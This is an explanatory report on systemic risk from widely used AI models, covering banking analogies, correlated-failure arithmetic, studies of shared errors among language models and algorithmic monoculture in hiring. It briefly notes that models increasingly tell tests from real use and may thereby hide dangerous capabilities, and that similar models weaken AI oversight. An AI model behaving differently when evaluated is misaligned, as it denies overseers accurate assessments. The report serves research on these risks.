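# Systemic risks from widely deployed AI and how they differ from dangerous-capability risks

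## What systemic risk from AI means and how it differs from dangerous capabilities

Systemic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that many parts of a system, such as a country's hospitals or banks, fail or change together because of the AI they rely on, harming the system as a whole. It differs from the risk a single AI model poses through its own abilities, although the two often occur together.

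Help with weapons is the standard example of a risk from one model's abilities, because a single malicious user with access to the model could cause the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how several AI companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards.

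Suppose most hospitals in a country use the same AI model to summarise patients' records. The model is competent but has no unusual skills. An update introduces a fault, and the summaries start to leave out some drug allergies. If only one hospital used the model, the incident would be serious but local, because staff could send patients elsewhere or ask a neighbouring hospital to check the records. When most hospitals use it, the neighbouring hospital has the same fault. Doctors across the country make the same mistake in the same week, and few unaffected hospitals remain where somebody might notice the difference.

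Both examples involve a general-purpose AI model, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. The company that trains the model is its developer. A model's reach is the number of people and organisations that use it, directly or through such products. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to a UN scientific panel's preliminary findings, reported in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), and companies in the US and China develop almost all the leading models.

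Developers have organised much of their safety work around dangerous capabilities, which are model abilities that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. Thresholds and safety cases suit the weapons example. But a developer could test the hospital model carefully and correctly find no dangerous capability, and the hospitals would still all depend on the same software.

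### The idea comes from banking

Economists developed the concept of systemic risk for banks. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it from the Great Depression through the formal definitions of the 1980s and 1990s to EU financial law after the 2008 crisis. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, concerns "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Schwarcz later emphasized how one event sets off a series of losses that pass from institution to institution or from market to market.

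Systemic failure can happen in two ways. In a cascade, one bank fails, its creditors lose money, and some of them fail in turn. De Bandt and Hartmann documented local failures spreading through the banking system in the 1930s. In the second, banks that hold the same assets can all fail from the same shock, even if none of them owes another money. The hospital example is of the second kind, since no hospital's failure causes another's.

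Sound banks can form a fragile system. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their troubles are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01 to the power of ten, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten have lent against the same property market and fail whenever it collapses, the chance is 1%. An inspector who visits any one bank finds the same 1% risk in both cases, and the average number of failures is also the same, one every ten years. But in the first case banks fail occasionally, one at a time, and the others take over their customers. In the second, decades pass without a failure and then all ten fail at once. Real banking systems lie somewhere between the two, and a regulator can't tell where by inspecting each bank separately.

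*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI suppliers, the companies that provide models, cloud computing or chips to others. It is reasonable for each firm to pick a leading model, but when many pick the same one, a fault, outage or security hole in that model affects all of them at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK's financial stability, has identified concentration among model and infrastructure providers as one way AI could create systemic risk. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues for auditing whole populations of models, much as financial regulators monitor exposure across institutions as well as within each one.

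The analogy with banking has limits. Hacker and colleagues point out that financial markets operate within fairly well-defined rules on capital, while AI systems are more opaque and feed back on themselves in ways that existing controls may miss. A bank supervisor can ask to see a balance sheet, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers and regulators struggle even to track all the applications a given model supports. Macroprudential instruments, the rules that protect the financial system as a whole, were a response to human failures. They do not address failures that emerge when AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) interact, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026).

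### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

Before general-purpose models were in wide use, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts viewed AI risks too narrowly. Analysts usually sorted these risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the chain is often much longer and that its earlier steps offer more opportunities to intervene.

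Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway network before the First World War as a historical example. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped to cause the war and widen it. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example is better as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it.

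Better evidence comes from the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for an emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off that brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better engineering or different incentives might have helped.

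Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for causes of this sort by imagining a change in one agent's behaviour. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have removed most of the danger, the ordinary labels are adequate. If the danger would have stayed about the same, its cause lies in the structure of the situation. They suggest that it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the avalanche off. In the hospital example, a more careful engineer would have caught this particular fault, but the hospitals would have remained just as vulnerable to the next fault by another engineer.

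But by "structure" they mostly mean incentives and competition, such as arms races, pressure to strike first, and the trade-off between safety and speed. They hardly discuss shared dependence on one piece of technology, and come closest when they remark that AI may favour big companies and so lead to monopolistic markets. They give a good reason to look beyond the single model, but don't explain how the many users of one model come to fail together.

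*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a follow-up that Jess Whittlestone helped write, treats structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than a third category beside them. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One reader objected to describing the Uber crash simply as an accident, since the engineers must have realised that switching off the brake would probably make the car less safe. The author replied that "partly" an accident might have been better wording, and that malice, incompetence and incentives are often mixed when things go wrong.

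### Keeping the model fixed

For shared dependence, a more useful thought experiment is a different one, in which the model's abilities and error rate stay the same but the number of people and organisations that depend on it changes. If the risk changes in size or kind as a result, it is at least partly systemic.

In judging the size of a risk, the damage from a single bad event matters more than the total number of bad answers. A model that gives one bad answer in ten thousand will give more in total simply because more people use it. In the hospital example, one faulty update harms far more patients when most hospitals have installed it, so the risk changes in size. It also changes in kind, because the neighbouring hospitals that could have helped are in trouble themselves. In the weapons example, an attacker with access to the model can do the same damage whether a thousand or a billion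 other people use it to write emails. Wide access does give more would-be attackers a chance to try, so even this risk depends partly on how widely the model is used.

The test also has a blind spot. Five hospitals might use five models from five developers who trained them on much the same data, and all five models might share a weakness. Counting the users of any one model would miss this; the thing to vary is how alike the models are. Hacker and colleagues allow for it by distinguishing four levels at which systemic risk from AI can arise:

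- **Single model:** many organisations adopt one model, and its biased outputs spread through hiring, lending and content moderation.
- **Multiple models:** institutions use models with similar training data or designs, and the models fail in step, for example by selling the same assets in a falling market.
- **Model and platform:** AI inside a large online platform creates feedback loops, as when recommendation algorithms that pursue engagement produce echo chambers.
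- **Model and institution:** AI inside government, finance or law enforcement entrenches a flaw, as when predictive policing sends officers back to the places where past bias sent them.

The fixed-model test applies most directly to the single-model level. The table below compares dangerous capabilities and systemic risk in their pure forms.

| | Dangerous capability | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
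| Cause | An ability of one model | Reliance by many organisations or people on the same or similar models |
| What someone must examine | The model and its safeguards | The pattern of use: who relies on which model, whether errors coincide, what fallbacks exist |
| Whether anyone need intend harm | Usually, in cases of misuse; no, if the model itself escapes control | No |
| When the risk becomes visible | Before release, if the tests work | Often only after wide adoption, and sometimes only when the failure comes |
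| Who can reduce it | Mainly the developer | Developers, other suppliers, the organisations that use AI, and regulators; rarely any of them alone |

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could cause tests to miss a dangerous capability. Even a perfect test of the model can miss systemic risk, because that risk depends partly on who will use the model, which is not yet settled when it is released.

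Many risks involve both wide deployment and dangerous capabilities. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes a scenario in which a security flaw in a dominant model exposes banks and government agencies to coordinated cyberattacks. Attackers would need the skill to exploit the flaw, which a second model with dangerous capabilities might supply. The damage would depend on how many institutions use the flawed model.

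Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that more capable systems also tend to be deployed more widely, which worsens what they call diffusion effects. These are the aggregate results of many AI systems in use at once, such as cascading failures. They argue that nobody can predict these effects by studying one model. They still consider capability testing useful against certain dangerous capabilities, but think it is relied on too heavily.

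### A category without agreed borders

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a systemic risk from AI. The broadest survey is by Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without the duplicates. Three researchers screened every title and abstract and passed 112 documents for a closer check, of which 86 went into the review. From these the team drew up 13 categories of risk:

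- control, security and warfare
- democracy, governance, power and fundamental rights
- discrimination, the economy and information
- the environment, harms to non-humans and irreversible change

The list is very wide. Under warfare, it includes AI that makes biological and chemical weapons more effective, which is close to the standard example of a dangerous capability. The list is this wide because Uuk and colleagues adopted the definition in the EU's AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and read it as covering any large-scale threat to society. They acknowledge that this departs from the meaning in finance. Hacker and colleagues object to the legal approach itself. They argue that defining systemic risk by the capabilities of single models contradicts decades of financial research in which interactions were central.

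Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of risk, which are things that cause or contribute to the harms. Several mechanisms from the hospital example appear in this list rather than among the 13 categories, such as algorithmic monoculture (many decision-makers relying on the same model or closely related ones), dependency on particular providers, and centralised platforms that become points of failure. They seem to belong among the sources, since a monoculture, for example, does no harm until something goes wrong with the shared model. The taxonomy cannot show how likely any of these risks are, because it is based on a rapid first reading of documents, many of them not peer reviewed, and the team set out only to describe what academics discuss.

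The *International AI Safety Report* changed how it categorised these risks between its two editions, within a single year. In the 2025 edition, Bengio described systemic risks as "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models" and listed six: labour markets, a global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright. A single point of failure is one component whose failure stops everything that depends on it. The edition's separate section on market concentration warned that a bug in one widely used system could disrupt finance and healthcare at the same time. The edition also acknowledged that researchers had no established way to model how such a failure would spread.

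In the 2026 edition, the part on systemic risks covers only labour markets and human autonomy (people's ability to form and act on their own beliefs and goals). Concentration has moved to the chapter on risk management, which lists it among the institutional problems that make AI hard to govern. Bengio and colleagues still write that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, that a fault in one can spread to everything built on it, and that models from separate developers may share vulnerabilities. They add that wider adoption over the past year has created more places where things could fail.

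The experts had narrowed the whole assessment to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left broader effects to other bodies such as the UN's scientific panel, so the move does not mean that they now think the danger is smaller. A shared fault in an unremarkable model does not fit that focus well. The UN panel does address the subject. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, quotes its finding that computing power, data and talent are concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries". McNeil objects that the panel also urges the rapid spread of AI, which would deepen dependence on the same firms.

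The 2026 edition alone contains two definitions. The introduction describes systemic risks as the result of widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, while the glossary refers to changes AI causes in human behaviour, organisations or social structures. The hospital fault fits the introduction reasonably well but the glossary poorly, since a missing allergy warning need not change anyone's habits or institutions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes systemic risks to interactions between AI systems and society, even when every system works as designed, and not to individual AI failures. Read strictly, that definition would exclude the hospital fault, while the older one by Kaufman and Scott would include it.

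This report uses "systemic risk" in a sense close to the older, financial one. It focuses on homogenisation (decisions, texts and ideas becoming more alike because people use the same or similar models), correlated failure (different systems failing on the same cases or at the same time) and concentration (dependence on a few suppliers). Job losses, environmental damage and copyright may matter as much or more, but they raise different questions and require different evidence.

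## When many AI systems make the same mistakes

If a model makes a serious error once in every million uses, and people use it a billion times a year, it will make about 1,000 serious errors a year. If the errors are unrelated, they happen to different people on different days, and the yearly total is usually within about 30 of the average. Hospitals and insurers are used to scattered accidents like these.

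Now suppose the model makes no serious errors in a normal year, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of receiving a faulty update that causes a million of them within a week. The long-run average is still 1,000 a year, but a million errors in a week would overwhelm people who could have dealt with a thousand. Correlation can therefore make errors harder to handle even when the scale of use, which sets their average number, stays the same.

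Backups also protect less when their failures are correlated, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of the ten banks. Three backup systems that each fail 1% of the time all fail together once in a million times if they are independent, but once in a hundred if they are copies with the same fault. Even if only one in twenty of each system's failures comes from a cause that disables all three, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the independent figure.

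### The chance of a very bad year

Firms that use AI are neither copies of one another nor fully independent, so it helps to have a model that covers the range in between. Credit analysts use one of this kind for large portfolios of loans. Give each firm a score for the year, made up of a common part M, which is the same for every firm, and a private part Z, which is its own:

score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z

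Both parts are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M might stand for the quality of an update that every firm installs, and Z for a firm's own staff, data and checks. The correlation between any two firms' scores is ρ (rho), a number between 0 and 1. A firm fails when its score falls below −2.326, which happens 1% of the time whatever the value of ρ.

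When M is good, almost no firm fails, and when M is very bad, many do. With a very large number of firms, the share that fails depends only on M, and the chance that this share exceeds some level x is

P(share > x) = Φ( [Φ⁻¹(0.01) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)] / √ρ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.282. For ρ = 0.3 and x = 10%, the part in square brackets is −2.326 + 0.837 × 1.282, or about −1.25. Dividing by √0.3 gives −2.29, and Φ(−2.29) is about 1.1%.

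| Correlation ρ | Average share of firms failing | Share failing in the median year | Chance that more than 10% fail in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.02%, or once in about 4,500 years |
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.3% | 1.1%, or once in about 90 years |

As with the ten banks, the average is the same in every case. The median is misleading because a strongly correlated system has fewer failures in a typical year than an independent one, so a run of quiet years is weak evidence of safety.

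The numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the risk in any real industry. In this model, ρ is the correlation between the firms' scores, which nobody observes directly, rather than between their failures. When the failure rate is 1%, a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 between one firm's failure and another's. An analyst could easily miss such a small correlation in a few years of data.

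### How safer firms can make a riskier system

Steps that make each firm safer can raise the chance that they all fail together. Suppose two banks can invest in two unrelated assets. In any year, each asset has a 9% chance of losing a fifth of its value and a 1% chance of losing three-fifths, and a bank fails if it loses at least a fifth of its investment. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%.

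Then both banks diversify, so that each holds half of each asset. A bank can now survive a moderate loss on one asset because the other half of its portfolio offsets it. It fails only if both assets suffer moderate losses (0.81%) or at least one suffers a severe loss (1.99%), so its chance of failure falls from 10% to 2.8%. But the two banks now hold the same portfolio and always fail together, so the chance of a joint failure rises from 1% to 2.8%.

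Which arrangement is better depends on how much a joint failure costs. An economy can usually absorb one bank's failure but struggles when many fail at once, so the cost grows faster than the number of failures. In this example, diversification makes the system worse if a joint failure costs more than ten times as much as a single one. A bank regulator therefore has to choose between letting each bank make itself as stable as it can and requiring some difference between banks to protect the whole system.

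An organisation that replaces its own mediocre model with the market leader is much like the bank that diversifies. Its errors become rarer, but they now coincide with the errors of everyone else who made the same choice. The switch may still be right, for the organisation and for society, if the gain in accuracy is large or joint errors do little more harm than separate ones.

### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

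Shared errors also limit what anyone gains by asking several models and combining their answers, which is a common protection against mistakes. Suppose N models estimate the same quantity. Each error averages zero and has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² to get from the sum to the average gives

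variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Each error behaves as if it had one part specific to the model and one part shared by all the models. The model-specific parts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so they cancel more completely as N grows, and the term divided by N shrinks towards zero. The shared part is the same in every answer, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and ρσ² remains however many models are included.

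If each model's error has a variance of 100, averaging ten independent models reduces the variance to 10. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten models reduces it only to 37, and averaging a thousand reduces it to just over 30. Statisticians use the effective number, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), for how many independent models would reduce the variance as much as N models with correlation ρ. It cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.3, averaging any number of models is no better than averaging about 3.3 independent ones.

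Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which made thirty answers equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. The correlation was 0.59 for answers from different models, which made thirty equivalent to 1.65. Combining thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, but the reduction would have been 74–79% without a shared error on each question.

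Letting the models debate their answers did not help much. Three rounds removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the shared error unchanged. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the team more after the debate, even though they had little reason to.

Shared mistakes also limit what voting can correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

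### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared mistakes, based on the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. They excluded questions that either model got right because two good models agree on most questions simply by being correct.

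On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, and pairs that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third by chance. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

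More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures (the designs of their networks). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement is uninformative. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

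(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model gives to every option as well as its final choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Scores rose with the models' accuracy.

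More recent models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. On one test set the three models were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A panel of small open models was right only 63% of the time, but its members' errors had a correlation of about 0.2.

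In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges by the effective-number formula. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. However, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. On some of the 51 items, the models may therefore have read an ambiguous sentence the same way as a sizeable minority of people.

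### Shared errors in forecasts, and whether people copy them

Forecasts are closer to the decisions that organisations make with AI than multiple-choice tests are, because in those tests the right answer already exists. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events from questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose outcome the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

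Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle, worth about 1.3 independent forecasters (the usual formula gives 1.2). But the correlation between their errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models face the same outcome, which pushes their errors in the same direction. If half the events in a set of questions happened, two forecasters who chose their probabilities at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Stronger evidence is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

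Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict. They also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After Spiro adjusted for that, the remaining movement towards the models' predictions was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few questions, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to AI. Less experienced people might behave differently.

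Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were most biased on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. The forecasters could hardly have copied the models then, so Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, but that period had only 60 questions and the change could easily be noise. Shared outcomes may also inflate the earlier correlation, since both humans and models look too confident on a topic where few of the expected events happened.

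### How much agreement to expect

All these results depend on a comparison with chance, which can reasonably be defined in more than one way. Kim and colleagues' baseline treats every wrong option as equally attractive. Suppose instead that a question has nine wrong options, and 60% of the people who get it wrong choose the same one, while 5% choose each of the other eight. Two people who get it wrong independently will then give the same answer 38% of the time (0.6² + 8 × 0.05²), compared with 11% if the options were equally attractive. A good part of the 42% could come from questions with one especially attractive wrong option.

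Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, develop this objection in detail. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so the criticism comes partly from one of its own researchers. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards and allowed for the difficulty of each question. If two models both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more than their accuracy alone predicts, even with nothing else in common. Jo and colleagues used a standard method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model gets an item right is

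Φ(a × θ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also captures how tempting a wrong option is. Most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard a question is from the same models' answers. If all the models in a sample fail the same questions, the method treats those questions as difficult. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models from HELM, the method found almost no correlation among them, although they probably share designs and training data. The correlation reappeared as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's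 models got wrong. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when almost every available model makes them.

Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly correlated, some baseline with enough hidden factors makes the models look independent. Statistics alone therefore can't settle how much agreement is excessive, and an analyst has to decide which sources of agreement count as ordinary. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing varied models and questions, repeating the analysis with several defensible baselines, and investigating where the results differ. When they did this for the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had made the models than to their strengths in particular subjects. They conclude that some of the shared structure in that data is real, but they could not tell whether the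 same was true of HELM.

Other studies bear on the same question, and mostly find that some excess agreement survives a stricter baseline:

- Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair they estimated how tempting the wrong answers were from the other 36 models. Agreement still exceeded the baseline on average.
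- Hossain and colleagues estimated difficulty from how small open models did on each item. Adjusting for it left the correlation among leading models unchanged on one test set and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But an item that is hard for a leading model may not be one that is hard for a small one, so this adjustment could miss a lot.
- Kohli grouped items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, and found that this explained only about a tenth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved on the main dataset. It explained up to a third on others.

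The baseline matters more for evaluating remedies than for judging exposure. If every hospital's model misses the same difficult diagnosis, the patients suffer whether the cause is the difficulty of the case or a quirk that the models share, so the relevant measure of exposure is the raw rate at which models fail together. The cause does affect whether a remedy works. Switching some hospitals to another model will not help if the case is inherently hard, but a sufficiently different model might catch the error if the cause is a shared quirk.

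### Where shared errors come from

A shared base model is the most direct cause of shared mistakes, since developers often build a new model by modifying an old one. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 70B and the Llama 3.2 90B model that can also read images, gave the same answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues infer that the image-reading model is based on the text-only one. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. This is more puzzling, because Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

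Kim and colleagues compared all pairs of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. After adjusting for accuracy, they found that models with the same architecture agreed on errors about 8 percentage points more than other pairs, and models from the same developer about 7 points more. On HELM, the difference for a shared developer was only 2 points. The later studies are less consistent. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and others, while Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlation within families on one dataset but not on another. An organisation that buys from two developers may therefore get less independence between the models' errors than it expects.

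Shared training data is a plausible cause of these shared mistakes, and the best evidence comes from simpler systems. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared different kinds of model trained on the same data and found that the errors of every pair were positively correlated. The correlation was especially strong where the models relied on the same informative features.

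*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten different architectures that classify each pixel of an image from its spectrum of light. All ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, almost all from two classes. The cause seems to lie mainly in the images rather than the architectures, because the two classes have spectra that are easy to confuse.

No comparable experiment exists for the leading language models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes controlled experiments that varied how much two models' training data and tasks overlapped. But the researchers compared the models' internal representations, and models with similar representations don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

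Similar training methods may also lead models to make the same mistakes. After learning from large amounts of text, most language models go through further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared errors was stronger in models with this further training. Hossain and colleagues tested the idea directly by giving three small models one common form of preference training. The correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Judging from these small models, preference training alone doesn't seem to explain the much higher correlation among leading models.

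Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could pass errors on directly, because the new model learns the old one's wrong answers along with its right ones. Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers partly to avoid this effect, and still found the trend. That precaution fails if one developer distils another's model. None of these studies isolates how much distillation contributes, so its role is still conjecture.

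The link with accuracy may have a simpler explanation. As models improve, their remaining mistakes are concentrated on the hardest questions and on questions where the answer key is wrong. On the latter, very good models will all give the true answer and be marked wrong. If 4% of a key's labels were wrong, they could account for about half the errors of a model that scores 92%, and the best models would share nearly all of these apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels barely affected their results, but they checked this with the small open models, whose many genuine errors would hide the effect. Fortuna and Bertalanič audited their own answer key and concluded that mistakes in it were not the main source of shared error on their questions.

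All 15 models in the study overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards roughly a million. People show a similar bias towards the middle of a range. The models' bias explained only about 17% of their shared error. The rest could come from similar training text, the questions themselves, or something nobody has identified.

### From test questions to failures in use

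When two models miss the same test question, it suggests that they would mishandle the same kind of case, but not that they would fail at the same time. In the hospital example, models from several developers might all overlook the same rare allergy. The affected patients would arrive one by one over several years, so no hospital would be overwhelmed. Patients would still be harmed, and one who sought a second opinion might get the same mistake twice. But the hospitals would not fail together the way firms do in the model of the bad year.

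Many AI systems will fail at once only if they all face a difficult case together. This could be a new drug that no model knows about, a new kind of fraud aimed at every bank in the same month, or a price shock that many trading systems interpret in the same way. Shared errors make such an event more dangerous, but a benchmark can't show how often one will occur.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on any given question, the errors in a model's repeated answers scattered independently around a shared mistake, so knowing that one answer was unusually high didn't help predict the next. The high correlation appeared only across many questions, because the answers were all too high on some and all too low on others. A correlation from a benchmark therefore can't be used as ρ in the model of failing firms, because it reflects which questions models get wrong rather than how firms' fortunes move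 together from year to year.

Organisations also add their own instructions to a model, connect it to different databases and have staff check different things, any of which can make two users of the same model see different errors. Most benchmark questions are multiple choice, which makes wrong answers more likely to match than in free text. Some shared errors come from the test itself. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined 24 models and found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in their errors was a preference for particular answer letters, though this depended mainly on one very small model. Such a bias would have no effect in a hospital, where patients' cases don't come with lettered options.

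Benchmarks can also understate the danger because they don't measure the outages and faulty updates that hit every user of a shared model at once. These can happen even when a model scores well and shares few errors with other models. To estimate how likely they are, investigators would need dated records of failures from many organisations, which benchmarks don't provide.

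## How shared models make decisions and ideas more alike

Reliance on the same model can do harm even without an outage or a faulty update. If employers use one model to choose whom to interview, or writers use it to brainstorm, their decisions or ideas become more alike. Researchers have studied this most closely in hiring, where many employers judge the same people.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

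Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that firms can hire worse people overall after each switches to a more accurate algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate's true value is the same for both firms, but the firms see only an imperfect ranking. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The two firms' staff are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. A randomly chosen firm hires the top person in its ranking, and then the other firm hires the highest remaining person in its own ranking.

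Suppose the candidates are Ana, Ben and Carl, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. For simplicity, suppose also that every ranking is either right or exactly backwards. A firm's own staff get it right 70% of the time, and the algorithm 80% of the time.

If both firms rely on their staff, there are three possible results:

- Both rankings are right (49%), and the firms hire Ana and Ben, worth 12 together.
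- One is right and the other backwards (42%), and they hire Ana and Carl, worth 10.
- Both are backwards (9%), and they hire Carl and Ben, worth 2.

The average total is 10.26. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire Ana and Ben 80% of the time and Carl and Ben 20% of the time, for an average of 10.00. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but two independent rankings give Ana two chances to be hired. At least one of the two rankings is right 91% of the time, compared with 80% for the algorithm.

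The firms adopt the algorithm anyway. Here is the average value of the person a firm hires, allowing for the random order:

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each averages 5.00, compared with 5.13 when neither does. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

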